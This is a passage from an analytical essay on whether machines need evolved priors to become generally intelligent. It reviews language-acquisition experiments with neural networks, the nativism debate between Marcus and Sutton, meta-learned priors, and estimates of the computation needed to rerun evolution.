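A child could turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Both rules produce "Is the dog hungry?" But for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the second gives the correct question. Chomsky argued that children hear few or no sentences that show which rule is right, yet they all end up with the second. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, three- to five-year-olds made other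 mistakes with such questions, but not the one the first rule predicts. Children must therefore prefer rules based on sentence structure before they have evidence for them.

This argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, is an instance of premise 1, and its logic is sound if children's evidence doesn't favour either rule. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed that condition in 2002, pointing out that the supposedly missing sentences occur in ordinary English. Other kinds of sentence might also give indirect evidence that structure matters. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that children have some preference for structure. Showing that this preference is innate and specific to language requires a further argument.

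To test what a child could learn from speech alone, Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, trained transformers and an older type of network on transcripts of speech to children, in an amount similar to what a child hears. The networks became good at predicting the next word, but they formed questions in a way that was closer to the wrong rule. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, pretrained transformers on speech to children and then taught them to form questions. These networks came to prefer the right rule with about a tenth of the pretraining data needed when the text came from Wikipedia or the web. A preference for structure therefore doesn't have to be innate, but the results depend too much on how the network learned to show that an ordinary network would reliably acquire this preference from a child's experience. Griffiths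 and colleagues note that networks can also get preferences for rule-like patterns from meta-learning. Neither study gave the networks any information about what speakers meant or were doing, and such information might help a child see that "the dog that is barking" is a single unit.

### Learning language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a separate contest for 10 million. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues chose this limit because children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

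One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the second edition, in 2024, the winning model, GPT-BERT, scored about 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. This is very good evidence that a network without an innate grammar can learn to tell most grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones from as many words as a child hears. But on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about physical and social situations, the same model scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

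The winner of the first edition used a modified transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT combined this with ordinary next-word prediction. These changes to the design and the objective helped more than presenting easy material first, which many entrants tried with little success. The organisers found that second-edition entries generally did better when they used more computation. Some of the early success came from training on the same text hundreds of times, so the 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes.

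A child's experience differs from a model's training data even when the number of words is similar. The models are trained on text already divided into words or parts of words, some of it from books and encyclopaedias. A child has to find the words in a stream of sound, but she also sees what people are talking about and gets replies when she speaks. In 2024 the competition's organisers let entrants add pictures, but no entry in that part outperformed the organisers' baseline models, so current methods can't easily use this extra information. BLiMP also doesn't test whether a model can hold a conversation or say what it means. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that models trained on a human amount of language are much less impressive than large ones, and take this as evidence that these networks lack human-like priors. The difference in experience might also explain part of the shortfall.

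### Can networks learn impossible languages?

Chomsky and others have also objected that language models would learn real languages no more easily than ones that no human could acquire. If so, we could learn nothing from them about how children learn. A rule that depends on counting words, for example, would make a language impossible for humans to acquire. Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this objection by changing the BabyLM text in various ways and training GPT-2 on each version. Some versions shuffled or reversed words. Another put the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural four words after the verb, as in "She clean the old kitchen floor -s".

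GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, although the difference was much smaller for the counting rule than for random shuffling. It had no innate grammar, but it had priors that could explain this. For instance, it reads from left to right and seems to learn relationships between nearby words more easily than those between distant ones. Tim Hunter objected that the counting rule was compared only with a rule that puts the ending directly after the verb. A preference for neighbouring words would favour English in that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show a preference for sentence structure.

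Two studies extended the test beyond English and reached different conclusions. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and found that it could largely, but not perfectly, separate real languages from impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used a wider set of languages and alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned a real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. The result seems to depend on which impossible languages researchers choose, as we would expect if the network's priors overlap only partly with ours.

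The human side of this comparison is also uncertain. Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, so linguists infer which languages are impossible mainly from what real languages have in common and from experiments in which adults learn artificial rules. Some patterns may be absent because they are hard to use in conversation or because of the history of languages, not because children couldn't learn them. And if GPT-2 does learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, it lacks a human preference, but it may still be able to learn English without one.

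### What does this leave of nativism?

Strong nativists hold that newborns need innate representations of objects, and children an innate grammar, because experience is too poor to learn from without them. This now looks wrong for recognising an object from new angles, since a network with very general priors can learn to do that from pictures of a single object in a white room. The evidence against Spelke's claims about innate knowledge of how objects behave is weaker. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that a network trained on about a week of video did better than chance at telling physically possible events from impossible ones. But it learned from video that people had chosen to film and put online, which is quite different from what a baby sees.

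The vision experiments fit a more modest form of premise 3 quite well. The networks depended on things evolution could have given animals, such as a tendency to treat successive views as related, reduced sensitivity to colour, and a drive to keep looking at one object. A small genome could easily encode all of these. Nobody has found a similarly short list for language that lets a network match a child when trained on only as many words as a child gets.

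## Must engineers build priors in, or can machines learn them?

Researchers helped the networks that learned from a chick's pictures by writing into the loss function the assumption that successive views belong together. Premise 4 of the argument from evolution starts with the claim that machines lack suitable priors, and a network with random weights does lack most of what a person takes for granted. Engineers could write the missing assumptions in by hand or find a way for machines to acquire them, and they have argued for decades about which is better.

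### What AlphaZero started with

Marcus describes cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate formats for representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and only a minimal $a$, such as a rule for adjusting weights. In a 2017 debate with LeCun, Marcus proposed ten things he thought AI systems would need from the start. They include representations of objects, places, paths, obstacles and what objects can be used for, a grasp of cause and effect, and the distinction between a type and its instances (two identical coins are still two coins). LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus later regretted leaving time off the list.

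The best evidence for LeCun's side came from DeepMind's game programs. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go, and its successor AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, by playing against themselves without studying any human games. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as "starting *tabula rasa*", which Marcus disputes. The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and countermoves and tallies how well each one turns out. They also used convolution, which treats a pattern of stones much the same way anywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero also exploited the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. The programmers had to know enough about chess to leave this out there, because it isn't true of chess.

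Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. It had convolution but no rules or tree search. He assumes the Atari program couldn't have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaZero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He also expected that a single system for both kinds of game would need more innate machinery than either program had.

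DeepMind built such a system, MuZero, in 2019. It received no rules, so it had to learn a model of each game. One part of its network turns what it observes into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and reward after a given move, and a third estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The tree search then runs on these predicted states instead of real board positions.

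| Built in by the programmers | Atari program (2015) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | no | yes | only the legal moves in the current position |
| Tree search | no | yes | yes |
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes |
| A way to learn a model of the game | no | no | yes |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games. Marcus was right that it would need tree search for the board games. But it didn't need the rules, and the component that replaced them works for any game, so MuZero could play a wider range of games with less built-in knowledge of each. Another of Marcus's complaints, that people pick up the rules of a new game quickly, still applies, because MuZero learned each game separately and played far more of it than any person could.

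### The bitter lesson

Sutton finds a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who relied on more computation instead. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants who programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to others using statistical methods that did much more computation.

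The explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. Sutton allows that the two approaches needn't conflict in principle, but working on one leaves a researcher less time for the other. He concludes that engineers should stop looking for simple ways to represent "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", which would rule out a good part of Marcus's list.

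Marcus and Sutton can both cite AlphaZero as support, because Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery and Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods, along with learning. Much of their disagreement over the program is therefore about how to classify tree search. Sutton also praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and a few invariances, but convolution is a built-in symmetry and one of the ten items on Marcus's list, under the name "translational invariance".

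Sutton's argument is about limits on computation, while the theory of priors is about limits on data. In a board game, a program can turn computation into data by playing itself, so a program with few built-in assumptions can make up for the lack by playing more games. Nobody can use computation in this way to produce more of the sentences a toddler hears. The experiments with chicks' pictures fit this distinction quite well, because the convolutional network coped with less varied experience than the transformer needed. Sutton is probably right about any field where data are plentiful or a computer can generate them. His examples are much weaker evidence about learning from little data, which people are supposed to be good at.

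### Writing in objects, agents and goals

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people learn quickly because they build models of the world and plan with them. They conjectured that someone who plays the Atari game *Frostbite* well could switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, with little or no further practice. A program that has only learned which action tends to earn points in each situation would have to start again.

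Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent that assumes from the start that a game contains objects of various kinds, that they move and collide according to rules, that some of them are agents with goals, and that certain events mean winning or losing. It works out the rules of each game by Bayesian inference, looking for a short simulation program that would reproduce what it has observed so far. It explores by touching objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and it plans by running the simulation forward. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, usually within minutes of play.

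This is very good evidence that the right assumptions can remove most of the gap in data, at least for simple video games. Dubey and colleagues' learning program had no such assumptions and needed far more practice than people did. But the agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to find the objects itself, which the simulated chicks failed to do. Its designers also knew roughly what kind of game it would face. Outside video games, the kinds of object and event are much harder to list in advance, and the builders of expert systems had already found that doing so takes a lot of work.

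Engineers may find it easier to build in a reward than a concept. In games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, and programs that explore at random hardly ever score. According to the LessWrong post on sample efficiency, a program called Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including this one, helped by an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The other things people find rewarding would probably not all be as easy to write down, according to the same post, because many are idiosyncratic and took hundreds of millions of years of selection to tune.

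### Can a network absorb somebody else's prior?

Instead of writing assumptions into a program, engineers can train a network on tasks for which those assumptions hold. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In one such language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B. The prior gives more weight to languages whose rules combine fewer basic operations. The prior comes from a 2022 program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which can learn such languages from very few examples but is too slow to use on real English.

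McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning. For each language $L$, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from $L$, and tested it on others. They then adjusted the *original* network's weights $\theta$ so that a future copy would do better on the test. If the copy takes a single training step, the two updates are

$$\theta_L = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}^{\text{train}}_L(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}^{\text{test}}_L(\theta_L)$$

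Suppose a network has only one weight, and each task requires that weight to be either 8 or 12. If a round of ordinary training covers half the remaining distance, a weight that starts at 0 gets to 4 or 6 after one round. Meta-learning would move the starting weight to 10, and one round would then bring it to 9 or 11.

The researchers tested the network on 56 languages that weren't used in meta-learning. It learned them from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program did, while the same kind of network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. It also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while Yang and Piantadosi's program took up to seven days. Unlike that program, the network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, and it handled some aspects of grammar, such as recursion, better than a standard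 network.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues object that the network has acquired only a good starting point, not a prior. In the one-weight example, suppose a small sample misleadingly points to 20 when the right value is 12. One round of training takes the weight from 10 to 15, but after many rounds it will be close to 20. A Bayesian learner would keep weighing the sample against its prior however long it ran. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network increasingly overfitted, most visibly on languages with a large variety of strings.

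They also looked more closely at one language, whose strings are a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs, so a learner has to count. McCoy and Griffiths's score compares only the 25 most common strings with the 25 to which the network gives the highest probability, and the network got a perfect score after training on 1,000 examples. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only for runs of up to 38 As. Yang and Piantadosi's program found the rule, which works for any length.

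| Training strings | Longest run of As in training | Longest run the network got right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The table is less damning than Well and colleagues suggest. A network that has seen at most four As and can handle 51 has done much more than memorise. But 10,000 times as much data brought it no closer to the rule, so it probably learned a decent approximation to counting. Under the broad definition, a starting point that makes some answers easier to reach is a prior, and so are the evolved starting weights of Midler and Vazquez's networks. This kind of prior is weaker because enough training can erase it.

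### A model that had never seen a language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on no human language, only sequences from randomly generated systems. Each system has 8 to 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1. A node updates its number from a few other nodes using a randomly chosen equation, with a little noise. Most nodes update at every step, but some update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates connections between distant parts of the sequence. At each step, eight nodes together determine one byte of output.

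Every training sequence came from a new system, so memorising old systems was useless. To predict the next byte, the network had to work out from the sequence so far what kind of system was producing it. This is similar to Solomonoff's learner, but the weighted vote is among random systems instead of computer programs, and the network has to learn to approximate it.

After 150 billion bytes of this, the researchers froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each byte. By the end of a million bytes, this one needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The figures aren't directly comparable between languages, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. A million bytes is roughly 200,000 English words, which a person would hear in about 100 hours at Patel's rate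 of 2,000 words an hour. The model also predicted computer code, piano music and recorded speech better than three standard compression methods.

After 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numerals was larger, the model was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People comparing numbers show a similar effect, which psychologists usually attribute to an innate sense of approximate quantity. The model had nothing like that built in, so such a pattern is weaker evidence for an innate number sense than it might seem.

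Predicting the next byte isn't the same as understanding a sentence, and the model predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. The researchers chose the settings of their random systems according to how well the resulting models did on real language, so some information about real languages got in, even though no text affected the weights directly. Evolution similarly selects good learners without copying what they learned. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2026, so other researchers have had no time to check it.

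### Training on cellular automata before English

Synthetic data can also prepare a network to learn from real text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on sequences of 12-by-12 grids, in which each cell has one of ten states. A small network with random, fixed weights determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Each sequence has its own rule, which the language model must infer from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The researchers used a compression program to discard rules whose patterns were too repetitive.

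Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of automata data and then on ordinary text. These models reached up to 6% lower perplexity, which measures roughly how many next tokens a model is choosing between, than models that started on text. They also reached the other models' final level up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with automata data even helped more than starting with ten times as much ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model early in training learns superficial patterns in text, such as which words occur together, while the automata data offers no such shortcuts.

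After the first stage of training, the researchers reset different parts of the network. Resetting the attention layers, which let a transformer use information from earlier in the sequence, removed most of the benefit. Keeping some of the other layers made learning from web text harder. Simpler automata worked best when the network went on to learn computer code, and more complex ones worked best for web text. The network therefore seems to carry over a general tendency to use earlier parts of a sequence to infer its rule, rather than anything specific to grids.

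The improvements on reasoning tests were smaller. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and there was no statistically significant gain on a programming test. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. A 1.6-fold saving also barely narrows the gap between models and people, which is 50,000-fold or more. The results are good evidence that a network can acquire useful priors from meaningless data, but these priors are not nearly enough to explain how people learn language.

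### Searching for the learner itself

In all these experiments, people still chose the network's design, how it learned and what it trained on. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposes automating all three with an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for network designs and learning rules and generate the training environments. He considers generating environments the hardest part, and very few people had worked on it when he was writing.

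Clune's first argument is historical and close to Sutton's. Computer vision researchers at first programmed everything by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 they let networks learn the features too. Clune expects that learning methods will also come to be learned instead of designed. His paper has a long table of hand-designed components, from convolution to curiosity, and he points out that researchers who continued by hand would also have to make dozens of them work together. If a search could find the components jointly, nobody would need to know in advance which priors matter.

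His second argument is that this is the only approach we know can work, because evolution has already done it. That is true, but it is a weak argument because evolution shows only that a simple process can produce general intelligence on the scale of a planet, and Clune himself calls the computation involved "unfathomable". He still thinks his route is somewhat more likely than hand design to produce it first, and that researchers should pursue both.

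The second part of the proposal has since had some success. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind described a system that discovered its own rule for reinforcement learning. A population of agents learned to play many games using a rule that was itself a neural network. The researchers adjusted that network so that the agents using it would earn more reward. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than any that people had designed, and beat several leading methods on games that were not used in the search.

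This shows that a machine can find a better learning algorithm than experts have found, which matters if, as Sutskever suspects, people simply have a better one than machines do. But it's a small step compared with what he has in mind. The researchers chose the games and the overall form of the agents, which still had to play a great deal to learn.

### Human text as an inheritance

The priors that matter most in today's AI systems came from pretraining language models on a vast amount of human writing, not from any of these routes. The people who wrote it had evolved brains and a culture, and their sentences are about objects that persist, people who want things, and events that cause other events. Many of the distinctions on Marcus's list would help a network predict such sentences, so it may learn them even though nobody programmed them in. There is direct evidence that at least one prior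 arrived this way, since almost all of the preference for simple sequences that Goldblum and colleagues found in GPT-2 came from its training on text.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to generate about 10,000 everyday problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as calories and weight, and to supply plausible numbers. About 75% of the relationships were linear, and most of those sloped upwards. The researchers then meta-trained a new network on these problems.

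Psychologists have long known that people learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and straight lines more easily than curves. The same was true of the new network. In one experiment, people had seen scatter plots and drawn the curve they thought lay behind the points. The network's curves were closer to theirs than those of a similar network trained on a prior that psychologists had designed by hand, especially where the curve went beyond the data (an average squared error of 0.022 compared with 0.042). The method also captured how people learn categories and make decisions, across 15 experiments in all.

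So human text seems to contain a fairly accurate record of what people expect. The study can't show whether people learned those expectations or evolved them. Rising lines may be common enough in everyday life that anyone could learn to expect them, but an evolved preference would produce the same results in this experiment.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called pretraining a crude version of evolution, meaning a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn other things. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution prepared it. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy thinks pretraining both fills the network with facts and develops more general abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He would like to keep the abilities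 and remove many of the facts, which he suspects models rely on too heavily.

The comparison with evolution is also weakest for those facts, because a genome is too small to pass on anything like them. Sutskever told Patel that he doesn't think pretraining has any human counterpart. He sees some resemblance both to evolution and to a person's first fifteen years, and thinks pretraining is an attempt to do the job of both. But he said a fifteen-year-old, who knows much less than a model, somehow knows it "much more deeply" and doesn't make the mistakes models make.

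In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton went further, arguing that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. Because it has no goal of its own, he said, it cannot learn from the consequences of its answers that they were wrong. In his view, animals learn mainly by acting and seeing the consequences, and imitation plays a small part even in people. He also regards language models as another way of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, as happened in his earlier examples.

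The objection applies fully to pretraining alone. It applies less well to current models, because companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Pretraining makes this possible, since a network with random weights would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem by luck and so would have nothing to learn from. The robot with the coconut lacked a starting point that made the first successes likely, which is also a large part of what evolution gives an animal.

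### Does a borrowed prior count?

Someone could object that if a machine gets its priors from people, who got theirs from evolution, then the machine's priors still come from evolution. Marcus makes a related point about those who call evolution just another form of learning. He says that with a definition that loose, one might as well count rock formations as a product of learning. He describes evolution as a way of building machinery with prior knowledge in it, "not an alternative to prior knowledge".

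He is right about that, so the success of language models doesn't show that a mind could become general without anything evolution supplied. But premise 4 is a different claim, that machines lack suitable priors. A machine can have suitable priors even if they first came from evolution, just as an engineer who copies the shape of a bird's wing still has a wing. The first half of the premise is true of a network with random weights, and it was a reasonable description of most AI systems when Marcus was writing, but it isn't true of a model trained on much of what people have written.

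Engineers might still have to build in some priors. People rarely write down what they never had to learn, such as how tightly to hold an egg, so a model has less chance to pick it up from text. Sutskever isn't sure whether pretraining can supply anything like the emotions that help people make decisions, but he thinks it might if engineers got good enough at extracting everything in the data.

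## Would general intelligence require repeating evolution?

The second half of premise 4 is that machines can't feasibly get an equivalent of evolved priors. If text doesn't teach a machine how tightly to hold an egg, engineers may have to find that knowledge by some kind of search. The search that would take the most computation is running evolution again on a computer, and a few researchers have estimated how much.

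### Counting every nervous system

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. This isn't the same as general capability, but it presumably requires a lot of it. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons. It is the product of three rough guesses:

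- Animals diverged from other complex organisms about 600 million years ago, and nearly all animals have neurons. She rounds this to $10^{16}$ seconds.
- Most of our ancestors over that time were probably tiny, so she takes nematode worms as typical and assumes a population of $10^{21}$.
- From the number of synapses in *C. elegans*, she assumes that a nematode's nervous system performs about $10^4$ operations per second. (An operation here is one addition or multiplication.)

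$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Using larger animals would make little difference. At her estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for a human brain, seven billion people together perform slightly fewer operations than the worms.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They gave each of the world's $10^{19}$ insects 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, though most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons running for a billion years. The computation needed to simulate them depends on how closely a program has to imitate a neuron. A very simple model takes 1,000 operations per neuron per second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million,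 and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only one operation per neuron per second.

These inputs give a total of $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ looks lower because it is in operations *per second*, for a computer that finishes in a year. Its lower end also seems to be about a thousand times too low for the inputs they list. With that corrected, their lowest total nearly matches Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed her figure in a two-month mentorship project in 2023. Their draft report, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, suggests $1.79 \times 10^{40}$ as an upper bound for readers who prefer its method, which starts from the energy computation needs.

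The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train xAI's language model Grok 4. Newer models have probably used more, but their developers haven't published figures. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations for the largest models of 2026. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, reaches the same number by assuming the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. The two estimates may not be independent.

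| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to the age of 32 (Cotra) | $10^{24}$ |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Training the largest models of 2026 (Nesov) | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
| The same (from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs) | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution performed is about 200 trillion times what Grok 4's training used. At that scale, Grok 4's whole training equals about fifty seconds of evolution. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another twenty years of growth at that rate would close the gap, but it is unlikely to last that long. Nesov expects the largest runs to reach about $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 2031, and Cotra's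 figure is still over 400 billion times larger. If machines could become generally intelligent only through a full rerun of evolution, premise 4 would be right for the foreseeable future.

### Why engineers might need far less

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom add that mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Cotra points out that ecology sets the size of animal populations, which are probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck has a large effect on which animals survive. An engineer could use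 smaller populations and tests in which luck matters less.

Each generation of selection also adds very little information to the genome. Suppose every pair of parents has four offspring, two survive to breed, and their genes alone decide which two. Selection then picks one half of the offspring over the other, which adds about 1 bit. At one generation a year, 600 million years would yield 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Dividing Cotra's total by this gives more than $10^{32}$ operations per bit. The real figure was probably lower, because sexual reproduction can combine good genes from different parents, and small animals breed faster and have more young. But even if selection gained a million times as much information, each bit would have taken about a third as many operations as training Grok 4.

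Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does. One way to find out how each weight in a network affects the error is to change the weights one at a time and run the network again after each change, but this would take a trillion runs for a network with a trillion weights. Calculus gives the same trillion answers with about as much computation as three runs. This works only if a program can calculate how the error depends on the weights, and nobody can do a similar calculation for the number of grandchildren an animal will have. But engineers can also use gradients to do part of what evolution did, through meta-learning.

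Engineers can also skip some of evolution's steps. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells energy. Even an AI-generating algorithm like the one Clune proposes could start with today's network designs instead of a few dozen randomly connected neurons. Learning within each simulated lifetime could also guide the algorithm's search, as in the Baldwin effect. Most importantly, engineers can copy what evolution has produced, as they do when they train a model on human writing.

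Shulman and Bostrom think that such savings could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't say whether it would be five, ten or twenty-five. Getting from $10^{41}$ down to the size of Grok 4's training would take about fourteen orders of magnitude. In 2012 they doubted that the savings would be enough to make rerunning evolution practical.

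Cotra offers some evidence that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did. Machines can recognise objects and control movement fairly well, abilities that natural selection improved in animals over hundreds of millions of years. AlphaStar's training took about $10^{23}$ operations, equivalent to about a hundredth of a second of evolution on her main estimate. If ability depended only on the amount of computation, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. But AlphaStar could play only one game and started by imitating people, so its success shows that engineers can produce particular skills with much less computation and is weaker evidence about general ones.

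### What the count leaves out

Both estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution cover only nervous systems. Evolution also had bodies and a physical world to test them in, which a programmer would have to simulate too. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, it would take far more computation than is feasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years, because robots can't be run faster than real time.

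They think that a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence anyway. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might show how capable a simulated animal is without running its brain for a whole lifetime. This seems plausible for mathematics but less so for things people rarely write down, since a very simple world would contain nothing like an egg.

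Cotra also mentions that the first animals had so few neurons that simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She nevertheless gives only about a 10% probability that training a transformative model with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than her evolution anchor. She would find 25% defensible but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50%. These are personal judgements, and she says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

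### What if evolution got lucky?

Rerunning evolution might also fail to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, evolving it on a computer would require simulating a vast number of planets, and $10^{41}$ operations would be nowhere near enough. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that a rerun would be likely to succeed because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

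Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Before she knows her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If she then learns she is in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. She therefore starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and learning she is in one of the first ten rooms brings her back to even odds.

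These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence either way, because all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under self-indication, if intelligence evolves on most planets with life in one scenario and on one in $10^{1000}$ in the other, our existence multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about $10^{1000}$. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that. Some people will find this too strong a conclusion to draw from merely existing. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives a positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. People who reject self-indication for these reasons have to look for clues in the history of life.

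### Crows, octopuses and locks

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same trait, is much better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our own case is, because our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

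This makes it unlikely that getting from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal takes extraordinary luck. It leaves three other places where luck could hide:

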